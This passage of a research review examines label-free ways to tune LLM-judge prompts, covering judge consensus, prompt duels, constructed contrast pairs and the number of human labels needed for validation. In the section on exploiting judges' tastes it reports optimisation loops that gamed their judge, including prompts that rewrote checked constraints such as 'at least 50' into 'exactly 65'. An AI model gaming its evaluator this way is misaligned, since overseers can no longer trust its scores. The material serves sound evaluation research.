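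5. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, using the texts that divided the judges and the judges' reasons. If there are texts that every judge passed and texts that every judge failed, it adds some of them as examples.

None of these steps uses a human rating.

Han and Kim also needed a control, because earlier work had found that almost any edit that adds examples or context can raise agreement. So the same editor, following the same instructions, rewrote clauses drawn at random from those the program had not selected. Each set of edits covered 23 clauses across the three datasets.

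The five judges, from three providers, were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench and dialogue replies from Topical-Chat, using six versions of each rubric. The experiment took 129,770 requests, and the evaluation calls cost about $237.

Han and Kim recorded four hypotheses in a dated protocol before any evaluation, though not in an outside registry. The first three concerned whether the edits would raise consensus above the original rubric's, whether they would change agreement with people, and whether they would raise consensus more than the control edits. Han and Kim counted a change in consensus as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. The fourth hypothesis was exploratory and compared judges from one provider with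 judges from several.

### Consensus rose on one dataset

The table shows the effect of editing the disputed clauses. Consensus is Krippendorff's alpha among the five judges. Agreement with people is Kendall's tau for SummEval, F1 for HealthBench and Spearman correlation for Topical-Chat, all computed from the judges' combined scores.

| Dataset | Consensus, against original | Consensus, against control | Agreement with people, against original | 95% interval for agreement |
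|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 | −0.037 to 0.021 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 | −0.043 to −0.003 |
| Topical-Chat | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 | −0.011 to 0.023 |

Only SummEval met the criterion for higher consensus, against both the original rubric and the control. This is good evidence that judges' disagreements can be used to find the clauses they read differently. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change.

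The interval for HealthBench lies entirely below zero, but the drop was no longer significant after a correction for nine comparisons. The edits had little chance to help there, because they affected only 5 of the 34 criteria and 15% of the items.

### What effects do the intervals still allow?

Tau on SummEval was 0.501 with the original rubric. The interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.037 to a gain of 0.021, so out of every hundred pairs of summaries, the judges could be putting about two fewer in the experts' order, or one more. The data come from only 20 articles, so the true uncertainty is probably slightly larger.

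Han and Kim's result is precise enough to rule out a gain as large as those ZEPO achieved from poor seed prompts, but not a small one. When Subasic and colleagues used human ratings to choose the best of five wordings, they gained at most 0.02 in correlation. The two studies used different measures, but Han and Kim's experiment probably couldn't detect a gain that small.

A gain might also be hard to detect because averaging five judges already removes most of their individual noise. Suppose the edits reduced only that noise and didn't change what the judges have in common. If one treats alpha as a reliability and tau as an ordinary correlation, a rise in alpha from 0.577 to 0.646 should then raise a single judge's agreement with people by about 0.024, but the panel's by only about 0.008, which is well within the interval. The edits could therefore have helped someone who uses one judge,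 even if they did little for the panel.

The control edits make this optimistic reading less likely. On SummEval they barely changed consensus but gave the highest tau of the six versions, 0.516. Editing the disputed clauses gave 0.494, a difference of −0.022 with an interval from −0.043 to just above zero. The control was also slightly ahead on the other two datasets. None of these differences is significant, but all three count against using consensus as an objective.

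The six versions also allow a rough check of whether consensus tracks agreement with people. The Spearman correlation between the two is −0.14 on SummEval, 0.32 on HealthBench and 0.41 on Topical-Chat. With only six versions per dataset, none of these correlations can be distinguished from zero. The version with the highest consensus ranked fifth of six in agreement with people on SummEval, first on HealthBench and second on Topical-Chat.

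### Why might clearer clauses not help?

Suppose a rubric asks for a summary to "cover the important points". One judge takes this to mean the main event, and another takes it to mean every major fact in the article. An editor can make them agree by choosing either meaning, but it has no information about which one the experts had in mind. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then consulting a few human labels or the original annotation instructions to settle what they mean. That seems sensible, although their rubrics were already the original instructions, so they would have needed labels.

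The procedure also misses any clause that all the judges misread in the same way, because it selects clauses by disagreement. Han and Kim found a likely example in their preliminary checks, a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that consisted entirely of such questions. Haiku's explanation correctly stated that the response should fail, but its verdict was a pass. If all five judges had made this mistake on every text, the clause would have had a disagreement rate of zero.

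The choice of judges and editor may also have contributed. Three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, and this overlap may have favoured wording that Claude models interpret similarly. On SummEval, under the original rubric, the average weighted kappa was 0.71 between two Claude judges and 0.58 between two small judges from different companies. But the two groups also differ in model size, so the gap may not be due to the Claude judges' shared family.

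### The quality being judged makes a difference

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of consensus depends on what the judges assess. Five model judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and three people used three rubrics to score the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. One rubric, task quality, covered requirements that a rater could check. Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two as subjective. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

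| Rubric | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the two subjective rubrics, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. If judges and people were measuring the same thing, a judge should agree with a person about as much too, with a correlation near 0.36, but the actual correlations are far lower. By the formula that relates reliability to validity, what the judges have in common correlates with what the people have in common at about 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality.

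The "geometry" in the title comes from treating each rater's scores as a vector. The angle between two vectors is $\theta = \arccos|r|$, where $r$ is the correlation, so a wide angle means weak agreement. Averaging the scores of more judges narrows the angle to the human scores until only the judges' shared errors are left. To see how close a panel could get, Mukherjee and colleagues held out one person's scores, then compared both those scores and the judges' scores with the average of the other two people's.

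For task quality, two judges were enough to match the held-out person. For linguistic acceptability, the average of five judges reached an angle of 67.6°, compared with 64.4° for the person. These angles correspond to correlations of 0.38 and 0.43. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of such judges would level off at 66.5°. The gap between a panel and one person is therefore smaller than the 58% in the table suggests, though a panel of several people would do better than one person.

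This is the best available evidence that the task matters, because the judges, the people and the answers were the same for all three rubrics. Its main weakness is that only one of them was checkable. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested judges on medical advice, where the average kappa was 0.445 between two judges but 0.128 between judges and people.

### Legal reasoning

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, report an even larger contrast. GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three language model judges then rated how comprehensive each step of its reasoning was. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges and only 0.09 among the students. The judges' correlations with the students' average ratings ranged from 0.16 to 0.33.

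Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid. However, the students' alpha is low partly because their ratings covered a narrow range, mostly 4s and 5s. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time.

The students' low agreement with each other also limits how well any judge could do. If their alpha of 0.09 is treated as the reliability of a single student, the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with that average. The best judge, GPT-5.5, reached 0.33, which looks much better against that maximum. The students and the judges also ranked the three prompts given to GPT-5.4 in the same order. The study is therefore weak evidence that consensus misleads, but it shows that the judges' high agreement with each other overstates their agreement with people.

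### UDA: adjusting judges towards their average

The best result for consensus comes from *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ten models answered 100 open-ended prompts and judged each other's answers in pairs. Each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, in which, as in chess, a win against a stronger opponent earns more points. A small neural network then adjusted how much each comparison counted, using features such as how closely each answer resembled the judge's own. It was trained, without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges.

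The average correlation between a judge's ratings and people's rose 24.7%, from 0.651 to 0.812. The network had trained on different prompts, so it had not simply memorised the comparisons.

An appendix to the earlier version, *UDA* (2025), lists every judge's ratings. Comparing them with the human ratings shows that two judges supplied about four-fifths of the gain. Claude 3.5's correlation rose from −0.17 to 0.45, and GLM-4-Flash's from 0.11 to 0.77. The other eight averaged about 0.82 before the adjustment and 0.86 after it, though GPT-4o fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86. This makes sense, because moving towards the panel can only help a judge if the panel agrees with people more than that judge does.

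All the judges also made the same mistake. People rated Claude 3.5's answers the worst of the ten, with an Elo rating of 664. Every judge rated them higher, at 1,089 on average. After the adjustment, the average was 1,109, slightly further from people's rating.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without the features based on the judge's own answer. They report that this made the judges agree even more closely with each other, while their correlation with people fell to 0.510. But the ratings printed for this version don't fit that figure. Claude 3.5's ratings, for example, have a correlation of 0.88 with people's. The tables may be mislabelled, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

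The simplest method, averaging the ten judges' original ratings, agreed best with people. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.89, compared with an average of 0.812 for individual judges after the adjustment. Averaging is therefore the better choice for anyone who can afford to run the whole panel.

### Genii: training on typical answers

*Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Genii that retrains the judges. Each of three models writes several answers to an instruction, and an answer scores higher the closer its meaning is to that of the other models' answers. This comparison is the "polling" in the title; the models don't vote on verdicts. Genii then trains every model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

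The table shows accuracy averaged over five sets of pairwise comparisons, before and after training. The first three models trained together, and so did the last three.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 68.9% | 70.8% |

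Consensus seems to have contributed to these gains. When the researchers chose the preferred and rejected answers at random instead, Gemma ended up at 58.9% and Qwen 2.5 7B at 63.5%, no better than before training. But the weakest model in each group gained nothing, and Llama did better with random choices (51.0%) than with typical answers. The results contradict the statement by Liu, Xu and colleagues that every model improved on all the datasets.

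### Do weak judges gain by moving towards stronger ones?

In UDA, the judges that initially agreed least with people gained the most, whereas in Genii the weakest models gained the least. This may be because UDA corrects a judge's ratings from outside, so even a poor judge benefits from the panel's average. Genii instead trains a model to write and prefer typical answers, and a weak model may not become a better judge by imitating them.

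Neither method tests whether rewording a prompt towards consensus would work, because both leave the prompt unchanged. Their evaluations also measure different things from Han and Kim's experiment. UDA compares ratings of ten systems, each based on many comparisons, so much of the random error in individual verdicts cancels out, whereas Han and Kim compared scores for individual texts. UDA's gain is also for the average judge, while Han and Kim's main result is for a panel's averaged scores. A method could improve most judges without changing the panel's average.

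The task probably also explains part of the difference. Genii's training data included factual questions, for which a typical answer is often the correct one, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges agree with people most when a rater can check the answer. SummEval measures qualities such as coherence and relevance, where judges can more easily share a standard that people don't. But nobody has run rubric editing, UDA and Genii on the same texts with the same judges, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the method.

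For prompt tuning, the most promising use of a panel is probably to improve one cheap judge. A developer could average the verdicts of several stronger judges once, then choose the prompt that brings the cheap judge's verdicts closest to that average. This resembles the vote over prompts for a single model, but the votes come from different models, which share fewer mistakes. The cheap judge would still inherit any mistake the stronger judges share, such as the one UDA's judges shared about Claude 3.5's answers.

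## Can another model's preferences or constructed examples replace human labels?

Another model's preferences and constructed examples can each replace some human labels, but preferences are much less useful when the prompt being tuned belongs to a judge. Another model can choose between two prompts by comparing their outputs, and this works fairly well for prompts that tell a model how to solve a task. But to choose between two verdicts, the comparing model has to judge the texts itself, so tuning ends up copying its opinions. Constructed pairs, in which somebody makes one text worse on purpose, avoid this problem because the right verdict is known in advance. However, a judge may be able to tell which text was altered without noticing that it is worse.

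### Duels between prompts

Wu and colleagues treat choosing a prompt as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. Their method, the Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO), compares two prompts at a time. A model answers the same question under both prompts, and a judge picks the better answer. The judge's choice is the only feedback the method uses.

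Let $\mu(i,j)$ be the probability that prompt $i$ beats prompt $j$. Ideally one prompt would beat every other more than half the time, but preferences can form a cycle, so there may be no such prompt. PDO therefore looks for the highest *Copeland score*, the number of opponents a prompt usually beats:

$$C(i) = \big|\{\,j \neq i : \mu(i,j) > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}\big|.$$

Twenty prompts form 190 pairs, so 25 duels per pair would take 4,750 duels. PDO runs 30 rounds of 25 duels, or 750 in all, and uses a method called Double Thompson Sampling to decide which two prompts should meet in each round:

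1. For each prompt, count the opponents it could still plausibly beat, given its record so far. Keep the prompts with the highest count.
2. For each of these prompts and each opponent, draw a random win probability from a Beta distribution with parameters (wins + 1, losses + 1). The first contestant is the prompt with the most draws of at least one half.
3. Among opponents against which the result is still uncertain, draw again. The second contestant is the one with the highest drawn chance of beating the first.
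4. Run the duels and add the results to the record.

The random draws balance exploring against settling on a winner. If a prompt has won 18 of 25 duels against another, its draw exceeds one half about 99% of the time. If it has won 14 of 25, the probability falls to about 72%, so PDO is more likely to try other prompts.

After rounds 10 and 20, PDO replaces the ten prompts that have the lowest Copeland scores with ten variants of the top three. These *mutations* may change the tone or wording, or add invented examples. In a separate test, mutation significantly improved accuracy on 8 of 16 tasks and did not significantly reduce it on any.

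### How well did the duels work?

Wu and colleagues tested PDO on 16 multiple-choice reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the prompts and judging the duels. PDO's prompts were more accurate than those of the other label-free methods on 13 tasks. On a task about tracking seven objects, PDO's prompt reached 64.1% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for the next best method. But on two of the other three tasks, giving the model no instruction worked better than PDO's prompt.

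They also used labels to pick a prompt from the same pools of candidates, a comparison missing from the tests of ZEPO. Across 14 of the tasks, prompts picked with labels scored an average of 2.3 points higher than prompts picked by the duels. On a task about geometric shapes, the difference was 11.4 points.

This happened because the judge couldn't do the geometry. When two prompts led to different answers, Llama picked the better prompt's correct answer only 59% of the time on geometry, compared with 89% on tracking objects. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, these figures rose to 87% and 98%, and PDO then found better geometry prompts.

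Double Thompson Sampling itself made a fairly small difference. Wu and colleagues compared it with choosing duels at random on MS MARCO, a set of search questions with open-ended answers. After 15 rounds, the prompts it found scored 0.04 to 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale.

### A tree of prompts and a final tournament

*UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) arranges prompts in a tree. Each prompt has up to three children, which a language model writes by revising the prompt after seeing some of its outputs. A judge compares each child's outputs with its parent's on five questions, in both orders and on a five-point scale. The search favours branches whose revisions tend to win, but also visits branches it has explored less and avoids ones that resemble their neighbours.

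These comparisons show only whether a prompt beats its parent. To compare prompts on different branches, UPA assumes that each prompt $v$ has a quality $\theta_v$, and that its chance of beating prompt $u$ is

$$\pi_{v,u} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_v - \theta_u)}}.$$

Under this model, quality gains along a branch add up. If a child prompt beats its parent 60% of the time, its quality is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. If a grandchild then beats the child 60% of the time, the grandchild should beat the parent about 69% of the time. This assumes that preferences are transitive, which PDO's Copeland score does not require.

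Five questions give a very noisy estimate. With three wins out of five at both steps, UPA estimates the grandchild prompt's advantage at 0.67, with a standard deviation of 1.17. It therefore subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, keeps the top five prompts, and compares all five with each other on ten questions.

GPT-4o-mini averaged 69.3% accuracy on five benchmarks with UPA's prompts, 67.5% with PDO's, and 63.8% with the prompt UPA started from. Choosing the prompt with the best win rate against its parent gave only 64.7%, probably because a weak parent is easy to beat. The final tournament added about one point. On GPT-5, the same UPA prompts scored only 0.7 points higher than PDO's.

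*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) uses a simpler loop. It draws two prompts at random from a pool, and a model that sees only their outputs picks a winner and explains what was wrong with the loser. A second model then rewrites the losing prompt and adds the new version to the pool. On nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, average accuracy was 83.9% without labelled training examples and 87.5% with them. The 83.9% may still depend partly on labels, because PrefPO seems to have chosen the final prompt with labelled validation examples.

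| Method | What it explores | How it handles noise |
|---|---|---|
| ZEPO's greedy search | Five paraphrases of the current prompt per round | Scores each prompt on many texts, but doesn't revisit rejected prompts |
| PDO | A pool of prompts, plus rewordings of the leaders | Adds up wins over all rounds and retests uncertain pairs |
| UPA | A tree, in which it can return to an earlier branch | Uses both orders, penalises uncertainty and ends with a tournament |
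| PrefPO | A pool, plus rewrites of losing prompts | Keeps every prompt, so one bad verdict doesn't eliminate any |

A greedy search suits ZEPO because measuring one prompt's balance accurately takes little computation. It suits duels between prompts less well. SPO, an earlier label-free method, compares the current prompt with one revision and keeps whichever wins a majority of three votes. If the judge picks the better prompt 60% of the time and its votes are independent, SPO keeps the better prompt only 65% of the time.

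### What changes when the prompt belongs to a judge?

These methods were built and tested mainly for prompts that tell a model how to do a task. For such prompts, the model that compares answers doesn't have to be stronger than the one that writes them. UPA used GPT-4o-mini for both roles, presumably because recognising the better of two answers is often easier than writing it.

That advantage disappears when the outputs are verdicts. Suppose a judge finds summary A more coherent under one prompt and summary B more coherent under another. The comparing model can pick the better verdict only by deciding which summary is more coherent, which is the judge's own task.

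Let $K(x)$ be the comparing model's own verdict on pair $x$. If two judge prompts disagree on $x$, the prompt whose verdict matches $K(x)$ wins the duel. If they agree, there is nothing to decide. Over the same set of pairs, the winner is therefore the prompt that agrees more often with the comparing model, and the whole tournament reduces to maximising

$$C(I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[J_I(x_i) = K(x_i)\big].$$

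As with a panel of stronger judges, the comparing model can judge each pair once, and a developer can then tune the prompt to match its verdicts without using a bandit algorithm.

If the judge and the comparing model make independent mistakes, any comparing model that is right more than half the time will rank the judge's prompts correctly, given enough pairs. But shared mistakes can reverse the ranking. Suppose the comparing model is right 80% of the time. With one prompt, the judge is right 75% of the time and its mistakes are independent, so the two models agree on 65% of pairs. With another prompt, the judge is right only 70% of the time, but both models are wrong on the same 12% of pairs, so they agree on 74%. Ranking by agreement would then favor the worse prompt.

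Judge prompts can also ask for reasons, and when two prompts lead to the same answer, PDO's judge compares the reasoning. But Wu and colleagues found these comparisons noisier than comparisons of answers, and PDO generally did better when it gave them less weight. When the answers are verdicts, a confident explanation could also lead the comparing model to accept a verdict it would not have reached itself.

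### Checks for circularity

Kleinkop and colleagues point out that PDO's signal depends on the quality of the model that evaluates the outputs. Wu and colleagues warn that the search may favour a style the judge prefers. A further problem on MS MARCO was that Llama 3.3 both judged the duels and scored the final answers.

To check for this, they took ten prompts from PDO and ten from SPO, and had judges from other companies score the answers again. PDO's prompts came out ahead under every judge:

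| Scoring judge | PDO | SPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

So the advantage doesn't come only from Llama's own tastes, though the check can't rule out tastes that all five models share.

They also recruited ten graduate students to compare answers to 20 questions, without knowing which method had produced each answer. On average, 87% of the raters preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher. This is encouraging, but the comparison tested the judge that gave the final scores, which could see a reference answer, rather than the judge that decided the duels, which couldn't. Llama had also scored the two answers differently on all 20 questions, so the result doesn't show how it would do on closer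 cases.

### Do tuned prompts exploit the judge's tastes?

In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions. A strict judge, DeepSeek-V3, guided half of the prompt searches, and a lenient one, Qwen3-32B, guided the other half. Both judges then scored the answers to 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gain over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

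| Model answering | Tuned with strict judge: strict score | Lenient score | Tuned with lenient judge: strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.4 | +2.3 | +7.2 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.8 | +1.0 | +3.5 | +4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +4.7 | +3.2 | +3.9 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.0 | +5.8 | +12.1 | +6.7 |

Most of the gains from tuning with one judge remained under the other, which suggests that the prompts did not mainly exploit one judge's quirks. Prompts tuned with the strict judge lost about a quarter of their average gain under the lenient one, and prompts tuned with the lenient judge did slightly better under the strict one.

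Tuning overfit somewhat to the strict judge, whose feedback led to oddly specific instructions, such as one about how to treat general partnerships for tax purposes. Elganayni and colleagues recommend tuning with a lenient judge, but they tested only one judge of each kind, and the two differ in more than strictness.

It is less clear whether the legal quality of the answers improved. Elganayni and colleagues reviewed the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new answers more methodical and legally plausible, but all ten were also longer than the originals. Ten answers chosen for their large gains can't show how the answers changed overall. If both judges favor longer answers, the gains would also persist after the change of judge, whether or not legal quality improved.

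*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that some prompt-optimisation loops in commercial use gamed their judge, in one case by mimicking its phrasing. Singhal and colleagues tuned prompts to pass automatic checks of instruction-following. A language model flagged 37% of the prompts from PrefPO, and 86% of those from an older optimiser, TextGrad, for gaming the checks. One TextGrad prompt changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". The same model also flagged 13% of the original prompts, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures.

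A search over short paraphrases has fewer opportunities for such tricks than one that can add rules and examples. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that even a small change to a prompt can have effects that are hard to anticipate, so staying close to the seed prompt does not rule them out.

### Making one text worse on purpose

A developer can construct pairs by damaging good texts, then score each prompt by how often the judge picks the undamaged version. To tune a prompt for coherence, for example, the developer could shuffle the sentences of a good summary and check that the judge prefers the original. Unlike balance or consistency, this score can reveal a judge that systematically prefers worse texts.

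*BabelJudge* (2026) makes pairs by damaging a good reference answer, then shows the judge each pair in both orders. The original is labeled as the better answer, which is correct only if the damage makes the other one worse. Obvious damage easily meets this condition, but if the judge spots it under every candidate prompt, the pairs can't help choose between prompts. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) aims for harder pairs by asking a model for an answer that looks plausible to a casual reader but is worse in some substantive way. The label is then correct only if the model followed the instruction to make the answer worse.

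A model asked to change an example in a specific way often fails to do so. Chen and colleagues had a model edit scientific claims so that they went further than the evidence. A majority of the three people who checked the edits agreed that the claim had changed as intended in 246 of 288 cases, or 85%. For edits that turned a single observation into a general property, the figure was only 58%.

### Judges that train on their own mistakes

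In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) used constructed pairs to train Llama 3.2 11B to judge descriptions of images and answers to questions about them. They changed the model's weights rather than its prompt, but the same pairs could be used to score prompts.

Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Make pairs. For open-ended questions, the model writes an answer, then inserts errors into another of its answers while keeping the style and length. It might turn a city of skyscrapers into a suburb, for instance. For questions with short answers, it answers 16 times, and the most common answer becomes the better text if it occurs at least five times. A different answer becomes the worse one.
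2. Have the current judge compare each pair in both orders, and keep its reasoning only if it picks the better text both times.
3. Train the judge on the reasoning that remains.

The judge passed this filter on 19% of the data at the start and 43% by the fourth round. These are its accuracies on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark and category | Before | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench: overall | 38.3% | 53.8% |
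| VL-RewardBench: invented details | 30.4% | 51.4% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: overall | 49.9% | 53.9% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: questions about images | 56.5% | 68.9% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: safety | 31.7% | 32.9% |

The gains were large where the benchmark tested the kinds of mistakes that Lin and colleagues had constructed. Safety barely improved, and they note that they had constructed no biased or toxic answers. A prompt search using constructed pairs would probably have the same limitation. It could select wording that helps the judge find invented details without testing whether the judge recognises bias.

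The overall results are less impressive than the gains suggest, because guessing between two answers would score about 50%. Lin and colleagues also stopped training when the benchmark scores levelled off, so labels influenced the choice of the final model. The stopping point matters because accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 52.1% to 48.8% between the second and third rounds before rising again.

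Surprisingly, pairs based on the most common answer trained a better judge than pairs based on the correct answer, with average improvements of 8.6% on reasoning and 9.5% on questions about images. This is partly because more of the common-answer pairs passed the filter. Lin and colleagues also suggest that a judge can pick a correct answer for bad reasons, such as the answer's style, so a correct label doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

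### Could a judge pass without noticing quality?

Chen and colleagues raise a more serious objection in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. If the process that makes one text worse also changes its length or style, a judge can identify the worse text from those features alone. Searching for a prompt that scores well on such pairs might then select one that makes the judge prefer, say, the shorter text.

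Their test is to see how well a very simple program can do the same job. The program learns to predict the label from surface features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters, and has no access to the quality being judged. They define a dataset's *validation power* as

$$\mathrm{VP} = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{surface}},$$

where the two terms are the agreement with the labels that people and the best such program can reach, after correcting for chance. If the program does as well as people, a judge's high score on the dataset is not evidence that it recognises quality.

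| Dataset | Source of the label | Accuracy from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs about overstated scientific claims | How each text was made | 99.6% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Role in the pair | 54.7% |

The first row shows that constructed labels can fail badly, since the program got almost every pair right without any information about whether a claim was overstated. Human labels can have the same problem. Human votes on MT-Bench were easier to predict than the labels of the three benchmarks below it. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether this is because people really prefer longer answers.

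They did not show how much such labels mislead people about real judges. They designed an experiment to measure how much a leaky dataset overstates a judge's accuracy, but had not run it because it needs another round of human annotation.

### What would make constructed pairs safer?

Controlling one feature is not enough to stop surface features from predicting the better answer. RewardBench required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, so that judges could not do well by preferring long answers. As a result, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench, the hardest dataset to predict from surface features, includes every pair in three styles, so style is a poor predictor of which answer is better.

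Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the surface program's score next to the judge's, and testing judges with both edits that change the meaning and edits that change only the surface. They compare judges only at settings where at least 90% of verdicts stay the same after surface edits. At those settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to 56% of the changes in meaning and Llama 4 Scout to 9%, so the test separates judges well.

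A prompt search could use the same rule. It would discard any prompt under which more than 10% of verdicts change after surface edits, then choose the remaining prompt under which the most verdicts change after substantive edits. Nobody seems to have tested whether this method ranks paraphrases of a judge prompt in the same order as agreement with humans does.

The surface edits need checking too. Chen and colleagues used a model to write them, and it padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. In the first batch, most annotators thought the meaning had changed in 67% of cases. Rewriting the instructions three times didn't fix this, but a program that rejected phrases on a fixed list cut the figure to 11%. The researchers might not have noticed the problem without the annotators.

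*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tunes scoring guides to widen the gap between the scores of papers by human experts and text by a model, on the assumption that the experts write better. A guide could widen the gap merely by detecting who wrote the text. To check for this, the researchers tried human papers of low, medium and high quality, and found that the gap grew with quality, which would not happen if the guide only detected authorship. This check still needs a small set of human labels, because somebody has to rate the papers first.

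## How many human labels does it take to test a label-free criterion?

Testing a label-free criterion properly takes several hundred pairs of texts with human verdicts and at least 25 candidate prompts. Anyone with that many labels for a single judge would usually do better to use them to choose the prompt directly. The test is mainly worth running as research, because a criterion that worked across several judges and tasks would save other people from collecting labels.

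### Designing the test

The test uses one judge model, many candidate prompts, and labelled texts that played no part in the search:

1. Fix the judge model, the quality to be judged and the temperature.
2. Generate at least 25 paraphrases, each directly from the seed prompt. Paraphrases of paraphrases, which ZEPO uses, come in families of similar prompts and carry less information.
3. Compute the criterion for every candidate on unlabelled texts.
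4. Ask people to judge pairs taken from other source texts.
5. Run the judge on those pairs under every candidate, and measure its agreement with people.

Suppose the judge agrees with people on 60% of pairs under the seed, 70% under the average paraphrase, 72% under the prompt that the criterion selects and 75% under the best candidate. The researchers should then report three results:

- the *rank correlation* between the criterion and human agreement over all the candidates;
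- the *shortfall* of the selected prompt from the best candidate, here 3 points;
- the *gain* over the seed, here 12 points, and over the average paraphrase, here 2 points.

Picking a paraphrase at random would have gained 10 of the 12 points, so only the other 2 are evidence for the criterion.

Each judge model needs its own correlation, since a relationship across models may not hold across prompts for one model.

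### How many pairs do people have to judge?

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs under one prompt and 70% under another, and on 20% of pairs it agrees with them under only one of the two prompts. Then it agrees under only the better prompt on a share $b = 0.125$ of pairs, and under only the worse prompt on a share $c = 0.075$.

McNemar's test compares these two shares and ignores the pairs on which both prompts are right or both are wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, it needs about

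$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\Big)^2}{(b-c)^2} \approx 625$$

pairs. Testing each prompt on a separate sample would take about 1,250 pairs per prompt.

People don't have to judge all 625 pairs, however. If both prompts lead to the same verdict on a pair, its label can't show which prompt is more accurate. A developer can run both prompts first and collect labels only for the pairs where the verdicts differ.

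| Difference in agreement | Pairs with different verdicts | Pairs to run | Pairs to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 155 | 31 |
| 5 points | 10% | 310 | 31 |
| 5 points | 20% | 625 | 125 |
| 2 points | 20% | 3,900 | 780 |

This shortcut works well for comparing a selected prompt with the seed, but measuring the overall level of agreement requires a random sample. The shortcut also saves fewer labels with 25 candidates, because at least one will give a different answer from the rest on many pairs.

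At 8.3 cents per label, 625 labels cost about 52 dollars. If an oncologist charging 500 dollars an hour spent five minutes on each pair, the 625 labels would cost about 26,000 dollars, and labelling only the 125 disagreements would cost about 5,200.

These figures assume that the pairs are independent. As with balance scores, taking many pairs from the same article makes the estimate less precise. If the results for pairs from the same article have a correlation of 0.05, the number of pairs needed rises from 625 to 1,375 with 25 pairs per article, but only to 750 with five.

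### Can a model stretch the labels?

A stronger judge can further reduce the number of labels needed if people check a sample of its verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) adapts prediction-powered inference for this purpose. The simplest form of the method averages the judge's scores over all the texts, then corrects that average by the mean difference between human and judge scores on the labelled texts.

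When unlabelled texts are plentiful, the method can reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction of up to $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's scores and people's. Arawjo considers it worthwhile when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4. At 0.4, it would cut 125 labels to about 75. The accompanying software does not report results with fewer than 15 labels.

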